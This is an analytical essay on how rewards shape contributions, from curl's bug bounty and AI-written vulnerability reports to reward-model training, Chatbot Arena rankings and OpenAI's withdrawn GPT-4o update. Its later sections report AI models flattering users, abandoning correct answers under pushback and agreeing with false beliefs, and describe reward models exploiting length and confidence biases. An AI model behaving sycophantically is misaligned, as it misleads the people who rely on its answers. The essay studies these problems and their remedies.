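The policy's complaint about wrong answers describes the chatbots of December 2022 and gives no error rate. Models have since improved so much that in 2026 people used them to find real flaws in some of the most heavily checked software in the world. The complaint about checking is less dated, because an expert still has to read an answer to learn whether it is wrong, and a more convincing answer takes longer to check.

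*Unraveling the Impact* compared Stack Overflow with Reddit before and after the ban and found that Stack Overflow users changed how they wrote answers. The comparison covers language and votes, not correctness. The effect of the ban is also hard to separate from that of ChatGPT's release, because the two were only five days apart. Comparing with Reddit helps, since its users got ChatGPT on the same day, but programmers may have adopted it faster than other people.

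### Quora's machine answers

Quora took no such stand against AI-written answers. A February 2024 Slate article, excerpted on Slashdot, described a site full of repetitive and nonsensical entries, some of them AI-generated, with bots reposting questions from Reddit. By then, Quora had begun adding its own AI-written answers to some question pages and offering AI-generated images to accompany users' answers. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had invested $75 million in Quora to develop its chatbot, Poe.

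These reports don't show what share of Quora's entries came from AI, or whether people posted them for rewards. Quora's Partner Program stopped taking new English questions before ChatGPT appeared, so it cannot explain the AI-written ones. People may have wanted an audience, or traffic for something they were selling.

Quora changed its terms of service in the summer of 2023. David S. Rose, an investor who writes on the site, read the new terms as allowing Quora to train a language model on his answers unless he opted out. Quora said on its help pages that it was not using answers this way but might do so later. The fantasy author Mercedes Lackey took her work down and told Slate that the terms had driven away many of the site's best writers. She based this on what other writers had told her, which is weak evidence of how many left, but her account fits Ghosh and McAfee's model, in which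 people write less when they get less attention.

### The end of curl's paid bounty

Curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that it has thirty billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and servers. In 2019 the project began paying for reports of vulnerabilities, which are faults that an attacker could exploit. By July 2025 it had paid over $90,000 for 81 reports, or about $1,100 each, according to Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025).

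According to the same post, about two reports a week had arrived in 2025, and only about 5% described a real vulnerability, a far smaller share than in earlier years. Stenberg estimated that about 20% were "AI slop", worthless machine-written text. That is probably an underestimate, because he suspected AI in many other bad reports but could not be sure.

Three or four members of curl's seven-person security team worked on each report, for 30 minutes to three hours each, so every report took at least an hour and a half of the team's time. The team received 20 reports for every real vulnerability, which meant at least 30 hours of checking to find one. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl.

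Stenberg tried other remedies before ending the payments. HackerOne, the company whose website handled curl's reports, lowers a user's reputation score when a project rejects a report, but a newcomer can open another account. Bans failed for the same reason. According to the Linux news site LWN, Stenberg also asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Ridiculing bad reporters in public helped a little.

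The curl project stopped paying for bug reports at the end of January 2026. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the notice in which the project blamed the reward for giving people "too strong incentives" to make up problems. But Stenberg had written in July 2025 that many reporters seemed to believe they were helping, and he warned that some would continue without the money.

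Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports even in this period, according to the blog post *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, which cites a Swedish interview. The security company AISLE counts 24 fixes to curl's code and five confirmed vulnerabilities from its own AI tool in the last months of the bounty. AISLE sells the tool, but Stenberg also credits it with confirmed vulnerabilities. AI thus produced both good and bad reports in the same period and under the same reward, so a rule against AI authorship would have excluded real findings.

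### Better reports, and more work

In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg wrote that slop was no longer a problem and that reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. Between 15% and 16% of them described a real vulnerability, at least as high a share as in 2024. By May, curl was getting more than one report a day. The table compares these figures with the results of three scans that people ran on curl's code using AI tools.

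| Reports or scan | Reward | Number | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reports, first half of 2025 | Cash | About 2 a week | About 5% |
| All reports, March and April 2026 | None | About twice the 2025 rate | 15–16% |
| Scan with Anthropic's Mythos model, May 2026 | None | 5 | 1 |
| Review by the security firm Trail of Bits, June 2026 | None | 22 | 1 |
| Anthropic's OSS Scanner, November 2026 | None | 45 | 5 |

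At an hour and a half per report, checking took 30 hours per real vulnerability in 2025 and about 10 in 2026. But total checking time rose from about 3 hours a week to more than 10, and each confirmed flaw then needed a fix, an investigation of its history and a public notice. Stenberg wrote in May that he was spending almost every working day on security reports, and that his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time.

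The end of the bounty does not fully explain why the reports improved. Curl moved its reporting to GitHub when it stopped paying, then returned to HackerOne on 1 March, and the improvement dates from that return. AI tools were also getting better. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they saw the same trend. He asked them informally on social media, so their answers are rough evidence, but a change across so many projects at once probably has more to do with the tools than with one project's payment rule. Money was also never the only reward, since curl still credits the person who finds a flaw.

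By November 2026, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, according to *Actual curl rewrites in rust*. The project had paid for the same number in the first six years of its bug bounty. Volunteers and companies with AI tools sent this widely used program more reports in 2026 without payment than its team could handle.

### Bugs that reporters call vulnerabilities

The share of confirmed vulnerabilities makes the AI tools look worse than they are. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* describes how the curl team sorted 45 claimed vulnerabilities that Anthropic emailed on 5 November 2026. Five were real vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was so wrong that its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. So 41 of the 45 (91%) pointed to something that needed fixing. Of the reports from the public earlier in 2026, about 43% described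 an ordinary bug, so more than half were useful if confirmed vulnerabilities are included.

The Mythos scan had a similar result. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos in April 2026 because it was so good at finding security flaws. The scan's report listed five vulnerabilities as "confirmed", and curl's team agreed with one. Of the other four, one was an ordinary bug and three were behaviour that curl's documentation already explained. Trail of Bits sent 22 issues of varying severity, so its low count in the table partly reflects issues that it may never have presented as vulnerabilities. Stenberg's weekly email of 12 June 2026 also went out only a week after the review ended.

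Curl's team became stricter during 2026 about what counts as a vulnerability, because reporters kept submitting reports that relied on combinations of settings nobody would use in practice. The 11% from November is therefore not directly comparable with the 15% from April.

OSS Scanner also produced the most important report of the year. On 15 September Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a flaw that could, under unusual conditions, let a malicious server run its own program on a user's computer. Curl's team, which would have missed the report if it had ignored AI-written ones, thought the flaw serious enough to shorten its release schedule by two weeks.

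Most of the reports were useful, but there were too many of them, so curl began to limit when and where people could send them. It accepted none in July 2026, except from customers with paid support contracts. Stenberg called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while. Since 26 October, the team has asked people to report minor flaws in public, so that others can help assess them. Public reporting gives attackers slightly more time to use a flaw before curl releases a fix, and it doesn't reduce the work each report takes.

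### Programmes that still pay

Bug bounties that still offer cash have reported growth in both valid and invalid submissions. *Bug bounty businesses bombarded with AI slop*, a Financial Times article republished by Ars Technica, reports HackerOne's statement that submissions rose 76% in the year to March 2026 while the valid share stayed at 25%. At those rates, a company that had received 100 reports would now receive 176, with 44 valid instead of 25 and 132 invalid instead of 75. The valid share alone doesn't show the extra work of rejecting 57 more invalid reports.

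At Bugcrowd, a competitor of HackerOne, reports more than quadrupled over three weeks in March, and most were false. The security company Sophos said the share of valid reports had always been fairly low in its programme. Ross McKerchar, head of information security at Sophos, said some of the false reports came from experienced people who had built systems to scan programs and submit the results automatically. These people paid nothing for each extra report, so a low chance of a large reward was enough to make submitting worthwhile. Google's highest single reward so far was $605,000.

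Several programmes closed or paused. The software company Nextcloud suspended its bounty in April 2026 until it could find a way to filter reports. In the same month HackerOne paused the Internet Bug Bounty, a shared fund that had paid out more than $1.5 million since 2012, with 80% going to people who found flaws and 20% to work on fixing them. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts* reports that HackerOne said AI had shifted the balance between finding flaws and the capacity to fix them. This differs from Nextcloud's complaint because it can apply even when the reports are correct, if nobody has time to act on them.

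Google stopped accepting AI reports in March, according to Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026), and by October it had frozen its bounty for open-source software (Garland, *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*, 2026). The Hungarian technology site HWSW (2026) gave the economic explanation that AI has made it far cheaper to search for flaws, while the operator still pays to check the false ones.

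Other programmes kept their rewards and changed who may report, or how much:

- Node.js, a system for running JavaScript programs, received over 30 reports between 15 December 2025 and 15 January 2026. It then required a HackerOne reputation for valid reports of at least 1.0, as Node.js explains in *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026). Newcomers could at first still send a few reports, but from 19 February they had to contact the team by chat. The project later lost its bounty altogether, because the Internet Bug Bounty had funded it.
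- Apple limited the number of open reports in August after unchecked AI findings filled its queue, according to Ticong's *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood* (2026).
- GitHub, which hosts software projects, split its programme into a public and a private one in July, as Hale (2026) reports in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*.

A reputation requirement works only if a new account starts without access. Under HackerOne's ordinary rules, a person with a ruined score could open a new account and start again, and the first version of the Node.js rule allowed this too. The later version prevents it but also excludes capable newcomers, who have to gain access another way.

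GitHub tries to make people who report security flaws check their own findings. It wrote on its blog that it had no objection to AI, but that a report must include a working demonstration of the attack and the reporter must check any tool's output before submitting it. Findings that lead to small improvements without much effect on security now earn branded merchandise instead of money. This removes most of the reason to send many trivial reports without changing the large rewards.

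Requiring a demonstration of the attack is less of a burden than it used to be. Stenberg observes that reporters once found one very hard to write, and that it now takes a prompt or two. A false report still fails, because the attack doesn't work when the maintainers run the demonstration. On Stack Overflow, code that a reader can run would serve the same purpose. Answers about divorce law or a rash can't be tested this way, so an expert would still have to read them.

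Bram Cohen, who created the file-sharing system BitTorrent, argues for a refundable deposit in *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits* and suggests $100. At curl's average reward of $1,100, losing $100 on every rejected report would make reporting unprofitable for anyone with less than about an 8% chance of being right. With a $605,000 reward, the same deposit would deter only people with less than a one in 6,000 chance. Cohen would return the money to anyone who had made an honest attempt, which protects careful people but requires someone to judge how honest each attempt was. Stenberg considered a refundable fee in 2025 and thought it hostile for a project that wants to be open to everyone. Neither curl nor HackerOne had a way to collect it.

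### Rewarding originality

Bug bounties reward being right, but a story or an advertisement has no right answer, so a site has to decide what else to reward. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), Jo and Raghavan tested two possibilities in two randomized experiments with writers recruited on Prolific, a marketplace for paid research participants. In one, 200 people were each paid $5 to write a short story of 250 to 350 words. In the other, 400 people were each paid $4 to write a pitch of 100 to 125 words for a digital camera.

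The researchers randomly assigned half the writers in each experiment to work with a chatbot, GPT-5 Mini, and the other half to work alone. They also varied the bonus. Some writers competed for a limited number of bonuses for the most original texts. The rest received a bonus if a text scored well enough against a list of quality criteria, regardless of how many others did.

Chatbot users who were rewarded for originality produced more varied texts than those rewarded for quality. The difference was clear when they wrote camera pitches. A smaller experiment with stories found a difference in the same direction, but it was within the margin of error. Writers rewarded for originality used the chatbot about as readily but copied less of its text, and much of the extra variety seems to have come from their own editing. In the story experiment, they also spent up to 50% more time on their instructions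 to the chatbot, without a matching gain in variety.

However, texts written for originality scored somewhat lower on technical quality, and even the chatbot users with the most varied texts showed less variety than people who wrote alone. People with more AI experience relied on it more and produced more similar texts.

The two bonuses differed in competition and instructions as well as in what they rewarded. One was a contest with few winners, and the instructions told writers to stand out among thousands of entries. The other was a test that everyone could pass, presented as a homework assignment. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effects of the criterion, the competition and the instructions.

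An originality bonus discourages copying from a chatbot because many people who ask the same chatbot get much the same text. Jo and Raghavan found that the chatbot's complete drafts were strikingly alike, and several stories began with the narrator waking up. Jain and colleagues' proportional shares would also discourage copying on a question-and-answer site, because the second copy of a chatbot reply adds nothing. But a site that rewards originality on factual questions would also favour an unusual wrong answer over a correct one that somebody has already given.

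### When the buyer wants a human judgement

To keep participants from using any other AI, Jo and Raghavan ran their page in full screen and blocked switching tabs and pasting text from elsewhere. They dropped people who were inactive for too long and filtered out sessions in which someone wrote with suspiciously few pauses and corrections. Among participants given a chatbot, 91% of story writers and 83% of pitch writers asked it for at least one complete draft. These figures don't show how often paid workers secretly use AI, because the researchers required everyone in these groups to use the chatbot at least once. They do suggest that most people will let a chatbot write a first draft when one is available, even when their bonus depends on the result.

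This matters most to companies that pay people to compare two AI answers or label texts. A worker paid a fixed amount per judgement can finish more by asking a chatbot. The company cannot catch this by looking for wrong answers, because a preference has no right answer and the chatbot's choice will usually look reasonable.

Checking workers against one another may make things worse. Ho and colleagues based a proofreading bonus on what other workers had found, which made sense when those workers were people working alone. If many workers consult the same chatbot, they will agree with one another and collect such a bonus, while someone who judges independently will sometimes lose it. The buyer will mistake the high agreement for a sign of reliable data.

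Whether a person or a program found a bug makes no difference to curl's users, as long as the bug is real. The source does matter for preference data, because the company is paying for human preferences. If it gets a chatbot's preferences instead, the company trains its reward model on them and can't tell from its records that they didn't come from people.

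## Experiments on AI models trained and ranked by human votes

Preference data can mislead a model even when real people cast every vote, because people also reward qualities other than correctness. How much this matters depends on how a company uses the votes in training.

### From a vote to a training signal

A reward model gives every answer a score r, and the company fits it so that the scores predict the choices in its preference data as well as possible. For two answers, A and B, the usual formula comes from a method that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

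P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both does not change it.

Suppose a user asks for help with a plan that rests on a mistake. Answer A goes along with the plan, and answer B points out the mistake. Of 100 voters, 60 choose A. During fitting, each vote pushes the scores towards agreeing with it, and it pushes harder if the model gave it a lower probability. The pushes balance when A leads by 0.405 points, because the formula then gives A a 60% chance of winning a vote. At that point, each of the 60 votes for A pushes with a force of 0.4, and each of the 40 votes for B pushes back with 0.6.

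The company then trains the answering model to give higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for straying too far from its original behaviour. The ideal result multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(β × r), where r is the answer's score, and rescales the total to 100% (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, 2026). The number β measures how hard the company trains. In the example, each extra unit of β multiplies the odds of A against B by 1.5.

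| Training strength (β) | Model that first went along with the mistake 20% of the time | Model that first did so 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 66% | 7% |
| 10 | 94% | 37% |

If askers on a site like Yahoo Answers preferred agreeable answers 60% of the time, agreeable answers would win about 60% of their contests with other answers. A model trained on the same votes can end up giving agreeable answers far more often than that. Shapira and colleagues also prove that training has much less effect on a model that almost never wrongly agreed beforehand.

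They show that gentle training makes a model agree with mistaken users more often if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. Under hard training, a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can have the same effect, even if agreeing answers score lower on average. Such gaps in score were common in their experiments and shifted behaviour in every set-up.

Some developers skip the second round of training, generate several drafts and show the user the one the reward model scores highest. If 20% of drafts go along with the mistake, a set of ten will contain at least one such draft 89% of the time. If the reward model always scores those drafts higher, the user will see one just as often.

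### Votes taken from question-and-answer archives

Collecting new human comparisons costs money, and question-and-answer sites already hold millions of votes. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), from the AI company Anthropic, described an early training stage for reward models that was meant to reduce the number of new comparisons needed. According to Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), this stage used data from forums such as Stack Exchange. They later did the same on a much larger scale in *WorldPM*.

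The *Stanford Human Preferences Dataset (SHP)*, hosted on Hugging Face, uses the time of each comment to allow for the extra votes that early answers attract. It contains 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 Reddit forums on subjects from cooking to law, and includes a pair only if the later comment had the higher score. If a comment from 9 a.m. has 60 points and one from noon has 40, the pair is left out because the three extra hours might explain the lead. The pair would be included if the noon comment had the 60 points, since it would have won with less time to collect votes.

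One numbered rule on the dataset's page has the order reversed, but the data fields match the later-comment rule. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), which still uses four of the forums, also describes the later-comment rule. This rule excludes every pair in which the earlier answer was better, so a quick, correct reply can never beat a slower one in this dataset.

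The rule does not remove other biases. Reddit shows scores publicly. According to Hugging Face's page, a high score attracts further upvotes, and the preferred comment is not necessarily the more factual one, since most comments cite no sources. Every post dates from before 2023, which excludes nearly all chatbot-written text.

Hugging Face's *StackExchange Paired* contains more than ten million pairs of answers. Each pair matches a higher-rated answer with a lower-rated one, with at most ten pairs per question. The listed steps for building the dataset don't adjust for an answer's age, so its labels reflect the advantage that early answers have on Stack Exchange.

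Turning votes into pairs also discards the margin between comments. *VPO* (2024) gives an example from the Stanford data in which one comment was far ahead of three others that were about equally good. The usual method treats each step down the ranking as an equal win. VPO uses the vote counts to estimate how strong each preference was. One simple way is to add an imaginary vote to each side, so that a 2–1 result counts as a 60% preference and a 200–100 result as 67%. The Stanford team suggests the cruder remedy of training only on pairs in which one comment scored at least twice as high as the other.

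Wang and colleagues, most of whom work on Alibaba's Qwen models, compared three archives. They trained a separate copy of the same 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each archive, then tested each copy on comparisons from other sources. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Training votes | Predicts people's votes on chatbot answers | Picks the correct answer over an incorrect one | RewardBench, a general test of reward models |
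|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | 60.2% | 57.7% | 69.0% |
| Reddit | 55.1% | 59.4% | 77.0% |
| Stack Exchange | 62.8% | 62.1% | 84.4% |
| Stack Exchange, mathematics only | 62.9% | 62.0% | 83.3% |

Stack Exchange was the best source on every test, and its mathematics votes alone did almost as well as those from the whole network. Its voting rules may partly explain this, since voters there lose a point when they downvote. But its questions also more often have answers that a reader can check, and the experiment did not separate the two explanations. Even the best of these reward models picked the correct answer only 62% of the time, so a company that used it to train a model would often be rewarding mistakes.

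### Length, formatting and confidence

Longer answers tended to win on Yahoo Answers, and reward models quickly learn the same pattern. Early in training, Wang and colleagues' reward model agreed with voters 82% of the time when they had preferred the longer answer, but only 57% of the time when they had preferred the shorter one. The model's choices also followed length more closely than the voters' did. A reward model can therefore exaggerate a bias in the votes, and training the answering model can then exaggerate it further.

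More data reduced the model's reliance on length. As the team increased the number of pairs towards 15 million, accuracy kept rising on the pairs in which the shorter answer won and held steady on the others. The model had to learn a better signal than length to predict the pairs with a shorter winner.

The effect of style also depends on who is judging. The team measured how far differences in length and formatting distorted tests judged by trained experts, the public and GPT-4. Adjusting for style made little difference to the results from experts, but a large difference to those from the public and GPT-4. This fits Chen and colleagues' suspicion about Harper's untrained raters.

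Length is the easiest trait to measure, but *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists several others that can raise an answer's score whatever its content, including bold text, extra paragraphs and exclamation marks, as in "Sure!". Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts similar polish when an employer pays for what it can see.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested how five reward models scored answers that expressed doubt. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers to questions on general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. All five models scored wrong answers higher without the hedge than with it. When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

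A human expert who admits doubt on Stack Overflow may lose a few votes but can choose to be honest anyway. A model trained to maximize such votes will hedge less, even when it is likely to be wrong, so readers lose a useful warning.

### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that sycophancy is a general problem. They tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it, and often abandoned a correct answer when the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of the questions. When a user suggested a wrong answer, Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27%.

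To test whether votes caused the sycophancy, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons from a set Anthropic had collected from paid workers. GPT-4 labelled each pair of answers on 23 traits, such as which one was more truthful or more assertive, and a statistical model estimated how much each trait helped an answer win. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors of winning, but truthfulness also helped, and no single trait changed the chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. When the researchers optimized answers to score highly on the reward model used to train Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

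Agreeing with someone is often right, which weakens this evidence. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), at Meta, addressed this in *From Preference Data to Personalization* by also judging whether the user's claim was valid. An AI grader scored how agreeable each answer was on a seven-point scale. Its judgments of whether agreement was inappropriate matched those of the majority of human judges on 92% of 299 test items.

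| Votes | Winner more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Winner less agreeable | Gap when the user's moral or interpersonal claim was invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid workers playing the user) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena (people asking their own questions) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 points |

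In all three sets, voters preferred the more agreeable answer slightly more often than the less agreeable one. The gap was often widest when the user was right. The researchers conclude that voters do not simply like flattery, which weakens the explanation that many people drew from the 2023 study.

The Chatbot Arena result is less reassuring. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time, close to the 60% in the worked example above. Hard training on such a split can make a model strongly inclined to agree. The bias was also much stronger when users were wrong about a moral or personal matter, where agreement does the most harm. As the stakes of the user's claim went from low to high, the gap rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 among Anthropic's paid workers.

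This pattern is consistent with people rating answers to their own questions differently from raters who have nothing at stake. A person who has just described a quarrel with a friend wants a particular answer, while a paid worker who made up the quarrel may not. The datasets also differ in their questions and in the models that wrote the answers, so the comparison does not prove that the voter's role caused the pattern.

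Reward models show the bias more strongly than these averages suggest. Fein and colleagues picked out questions on which each reward model gave the correct answer its highest score, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases, depending on the model. When the user suggested the right answer, they agreed in 60% to almost 100% of cases.

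People seem to be bad at noticing when a model flatters them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes research in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased. If voters are bad at noticing flattery, asking them to mark it down will not remove it from the data. The paper also reports a 2025 test of seven model families, in which a simple statement of the user's opinion led models to agree with a false belief 63.7% of the time on average.

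### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI added votes from ordinary users to the training of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It finished releasing the resulting update on 25 April. The update flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act impulsively, and OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included several changes involving memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It did not isolate the effect of the thumbs signal, so its explanation is well informed but not experimentally tested.

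Before release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and found that they liked it. The model also did well on standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations used to decide a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company went by the users' response. The model had been trained on thumbs-up ratings from askers, so testing it with more asker ratings was unlikely to expose the problem.

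OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to giving short-term feedback too much weight and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in the blog post *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky. But OpenAI's account also gives a reason to keep using thumbs ratings, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A company could use the thumbs-down to find faults and give the thumbs-up little weight.

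OpenAI had also seen cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a general effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues have since found that, across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points, so training is not the only source of sycophancy.

The withdrawal shows a limit of the comparison with human answerers. A Researcher on Google Answers had a public star rating to protect and could lose work by giving bad advice, while GPT-4o faced no such penalty. OpenAI had a reputation to protect and acted once complaints spread, but a company can only respond in this way to faults that people notice. A warm reply that leaves someone confidently wrong may get a thumbs-up and no complaint.

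### Attempts to correct the bias

The simplest correction is to penalize length. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on scores from a leading reward model, and deducted points for every 100 tokens (pieces of words) in the answer. They compared three penalty sizes, with four training runs each.

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
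|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | – | Unchanged |

The length penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model became more confident and less accurate. This is probably because hedges take up words, so a model penalized for length drops them, and the reward model then scores the answers higher for sounding sure. Similarly, when an employer stops paying for one easily measured task, workers may move to the next one that pays.

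A developer who checked only length, or only the multiple-choice test, would have called this a success. The researchers prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably show whether a correction removed a bias or moved it elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true quality of each answer, because training produces new answers outside that set. A developer has to train a model with the correction, or at least use the corrected scores to choose among new drafts, and then measure several traits.

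The researchers looked for this evidence in 30 published studies of corrections and found it in none. In five, including their own earlier paper, *One Bias After Another*, answer quality fell in at least one setting. Another 12 showed that quality improved after training but didn't report what happened to other traits, such as confidence and sycophancy. The remaining 13 did not measure quality after training. Some of the corrections may well work despite this lack of evidence.

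Other attempts have changed the reward model instead of adding a penalty. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reduced the correlation between length and score from 0.533 to 0.468. This was the best result among the methods it compared, but most of the correlation remained. The ideal correlation may not be zero, because a longer answer is sometimes better.

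Attempts to remove reward models' preference for long answers can also overshoot. Fein and colleagues gave reward models three answers to the same school mathematics problem: a short correct one of about 170 words, a long correct one of about 480, and a wrong one. An older model chose the long correct answer over the wrong one far more often than it chose the short correct answer over the wrong one. Several newer models, trained on data selected to remove the preference for length, did the opposite and could prefer a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

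Their own remedy is to compare the reward model's internal activity on long and short answers, find the direction in which the two differ, and subtract that direction before the model computes a score. In the older model, this cut the correlation between length and score from 0.61 to 0.07 on a general test. Average accuracy across the five models fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The same method reduced the penalty for admitting doubt.

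Removing the direction linked to agreement did not work for sycophancy. It made the reward models less likely to back a user's wrong answer, but also less likely to back a right one. Agreement and correctness overlap too much inside the model for a simple subtraction to separate them. Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty on agreement just large enough to stop training from increasing it when the user is wrong. Someone first has to identify the questions on which the user is wrong, which is hard in subjects without an answer key.

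Companies can also replace human voters with an AI model that judges answers against a written list of criteria, as many developers now do. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values likely to cause trouble, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and trained a small model on criteria that either stressed each value or played it down. Stressing them raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. The effect was modest, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions, but an AI judge can evidently pick up a human weakness from its instructions. For human votes, the researchers recommend recruiting a wider range of people and balancing the data to include enough cases in which the user is wrong.

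### Rankings built on votes

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, also uses human votes to rank AI models. Anyone can enter a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. The site turns the votes into a ranking with the same formula that reward models use. It opened in 2023 as an academic project and soon became the ranking that the press and the industry followed most closely, so a high place is worth money to a model's maker.

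In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million votes on 243 models. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the ranking, and they began the study after noticing that the site showed voters their own model less often than rival models. They found that a few companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models in 2025.

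Part of the gain is luck. The researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The gap is within the margin of error of about 20 points for each score, but a company allowed to choose would report the higher one. By a rough calculation, the best of 27 identical copies, each with as many votes as these two, would gain about 20 points by chance.

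If the versions differ in quality, some of the gain is real, because the company has found the version voters like most. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models ranked between them. The paper's simulations of the overall gain are harder to use, because they show a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

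Private testing is similar to a Stack Overflow user answering from several accounts and then deleting the accounts that did badly. A model's maker has a reputation to protect, but in private testing it could protect that reputation by hiding its failures.

Companies also gained from the questions and votes themselves. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights together received about 30%. The researchers trained one model on mixtures with different shares of Arena data. When the share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test of Arena-style questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. It gained little on other tasks, so it had mostly learned to give answers that Arena's voters prefer.

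In December 2024, after Cohere had asked about the differences, the organisers published rules that promised to show models to voters at a consistent rate. Some unevenness is justified because a new model needs votes quickly, and the organisers had proposed favouring models whose scores were still uncertain. But between January and March 2025, the highest daily share for a single model ranged from 34% for Google and OpenAI to 3.3% for the start-up Reka. The rules also let the organisers retire older models when newer or cheaper ones beat them. Singh and colleagues found that 205 models had almost stopped appearing, while the site listed 47 as retired.

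They accept that private testing has good uses, such as letting the public try an unfinished model without knowing whose it is. They recommend limiting private versions, for example to three at a time, and requiring that every score be published. Publishing every score would remove the gain from luck, since readers could see the other 26 results.

Voters could also cheat. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found in simulations that false votes could raise a chosen model's rank, even though the site hides the models' names. A small campaign could change the order near the top, where several models often have similar scores. On the site's scale, a 17-point lead corresponds to winning about 52.4% of votes, so a model that had won 500 of 1,000 votes against equal rivals would need only about 50 more wins to gain 17 points.

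Anyone can vote on Arena, so it lacks the barrier to cheating that Stack Overflow creates by requiring voters to have earned reputation. But Arena's operator can search its own voting records for false votes, which the outside researchers who studied Stack Overflow's voting rings could not do.

### What archived answers do inside a model

If a company trains a model on an archive's text without filtering by score, an answer with five downvotes influences the model as much as an accepted one. The model also learns from the voters' judgement if the company uses the votes in training.

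Stack Exchange votes help most in training a reward model when a company has few new comparisons. Wang and colleagues trained a 72-billion-parameter reward model on 7,000 expert comparisons, either directly or after training it on Stack Exchange votes. Training on the votes first raised the model's accuracy at picking the working program out of two from 70.5% to 78.8%. With 800,000 new comparisons, it made almost no difference (82.3% against 82.4%).

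Vote archives can also lack examples that a model needs. In *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (2023), a model trained only on Stack Exchange upvotes scored some answers backed by relevant evidence below answers to a different question. People on Stack Exchange rarely post a reply to the wrong question, so the model had probably seen almost no examples of such replies receiving fewer votes. The researchers had to construct examples and add them. Human voters recognise an irrelevant answer at once, so the error came from missing data rather than from the voters' judgment.

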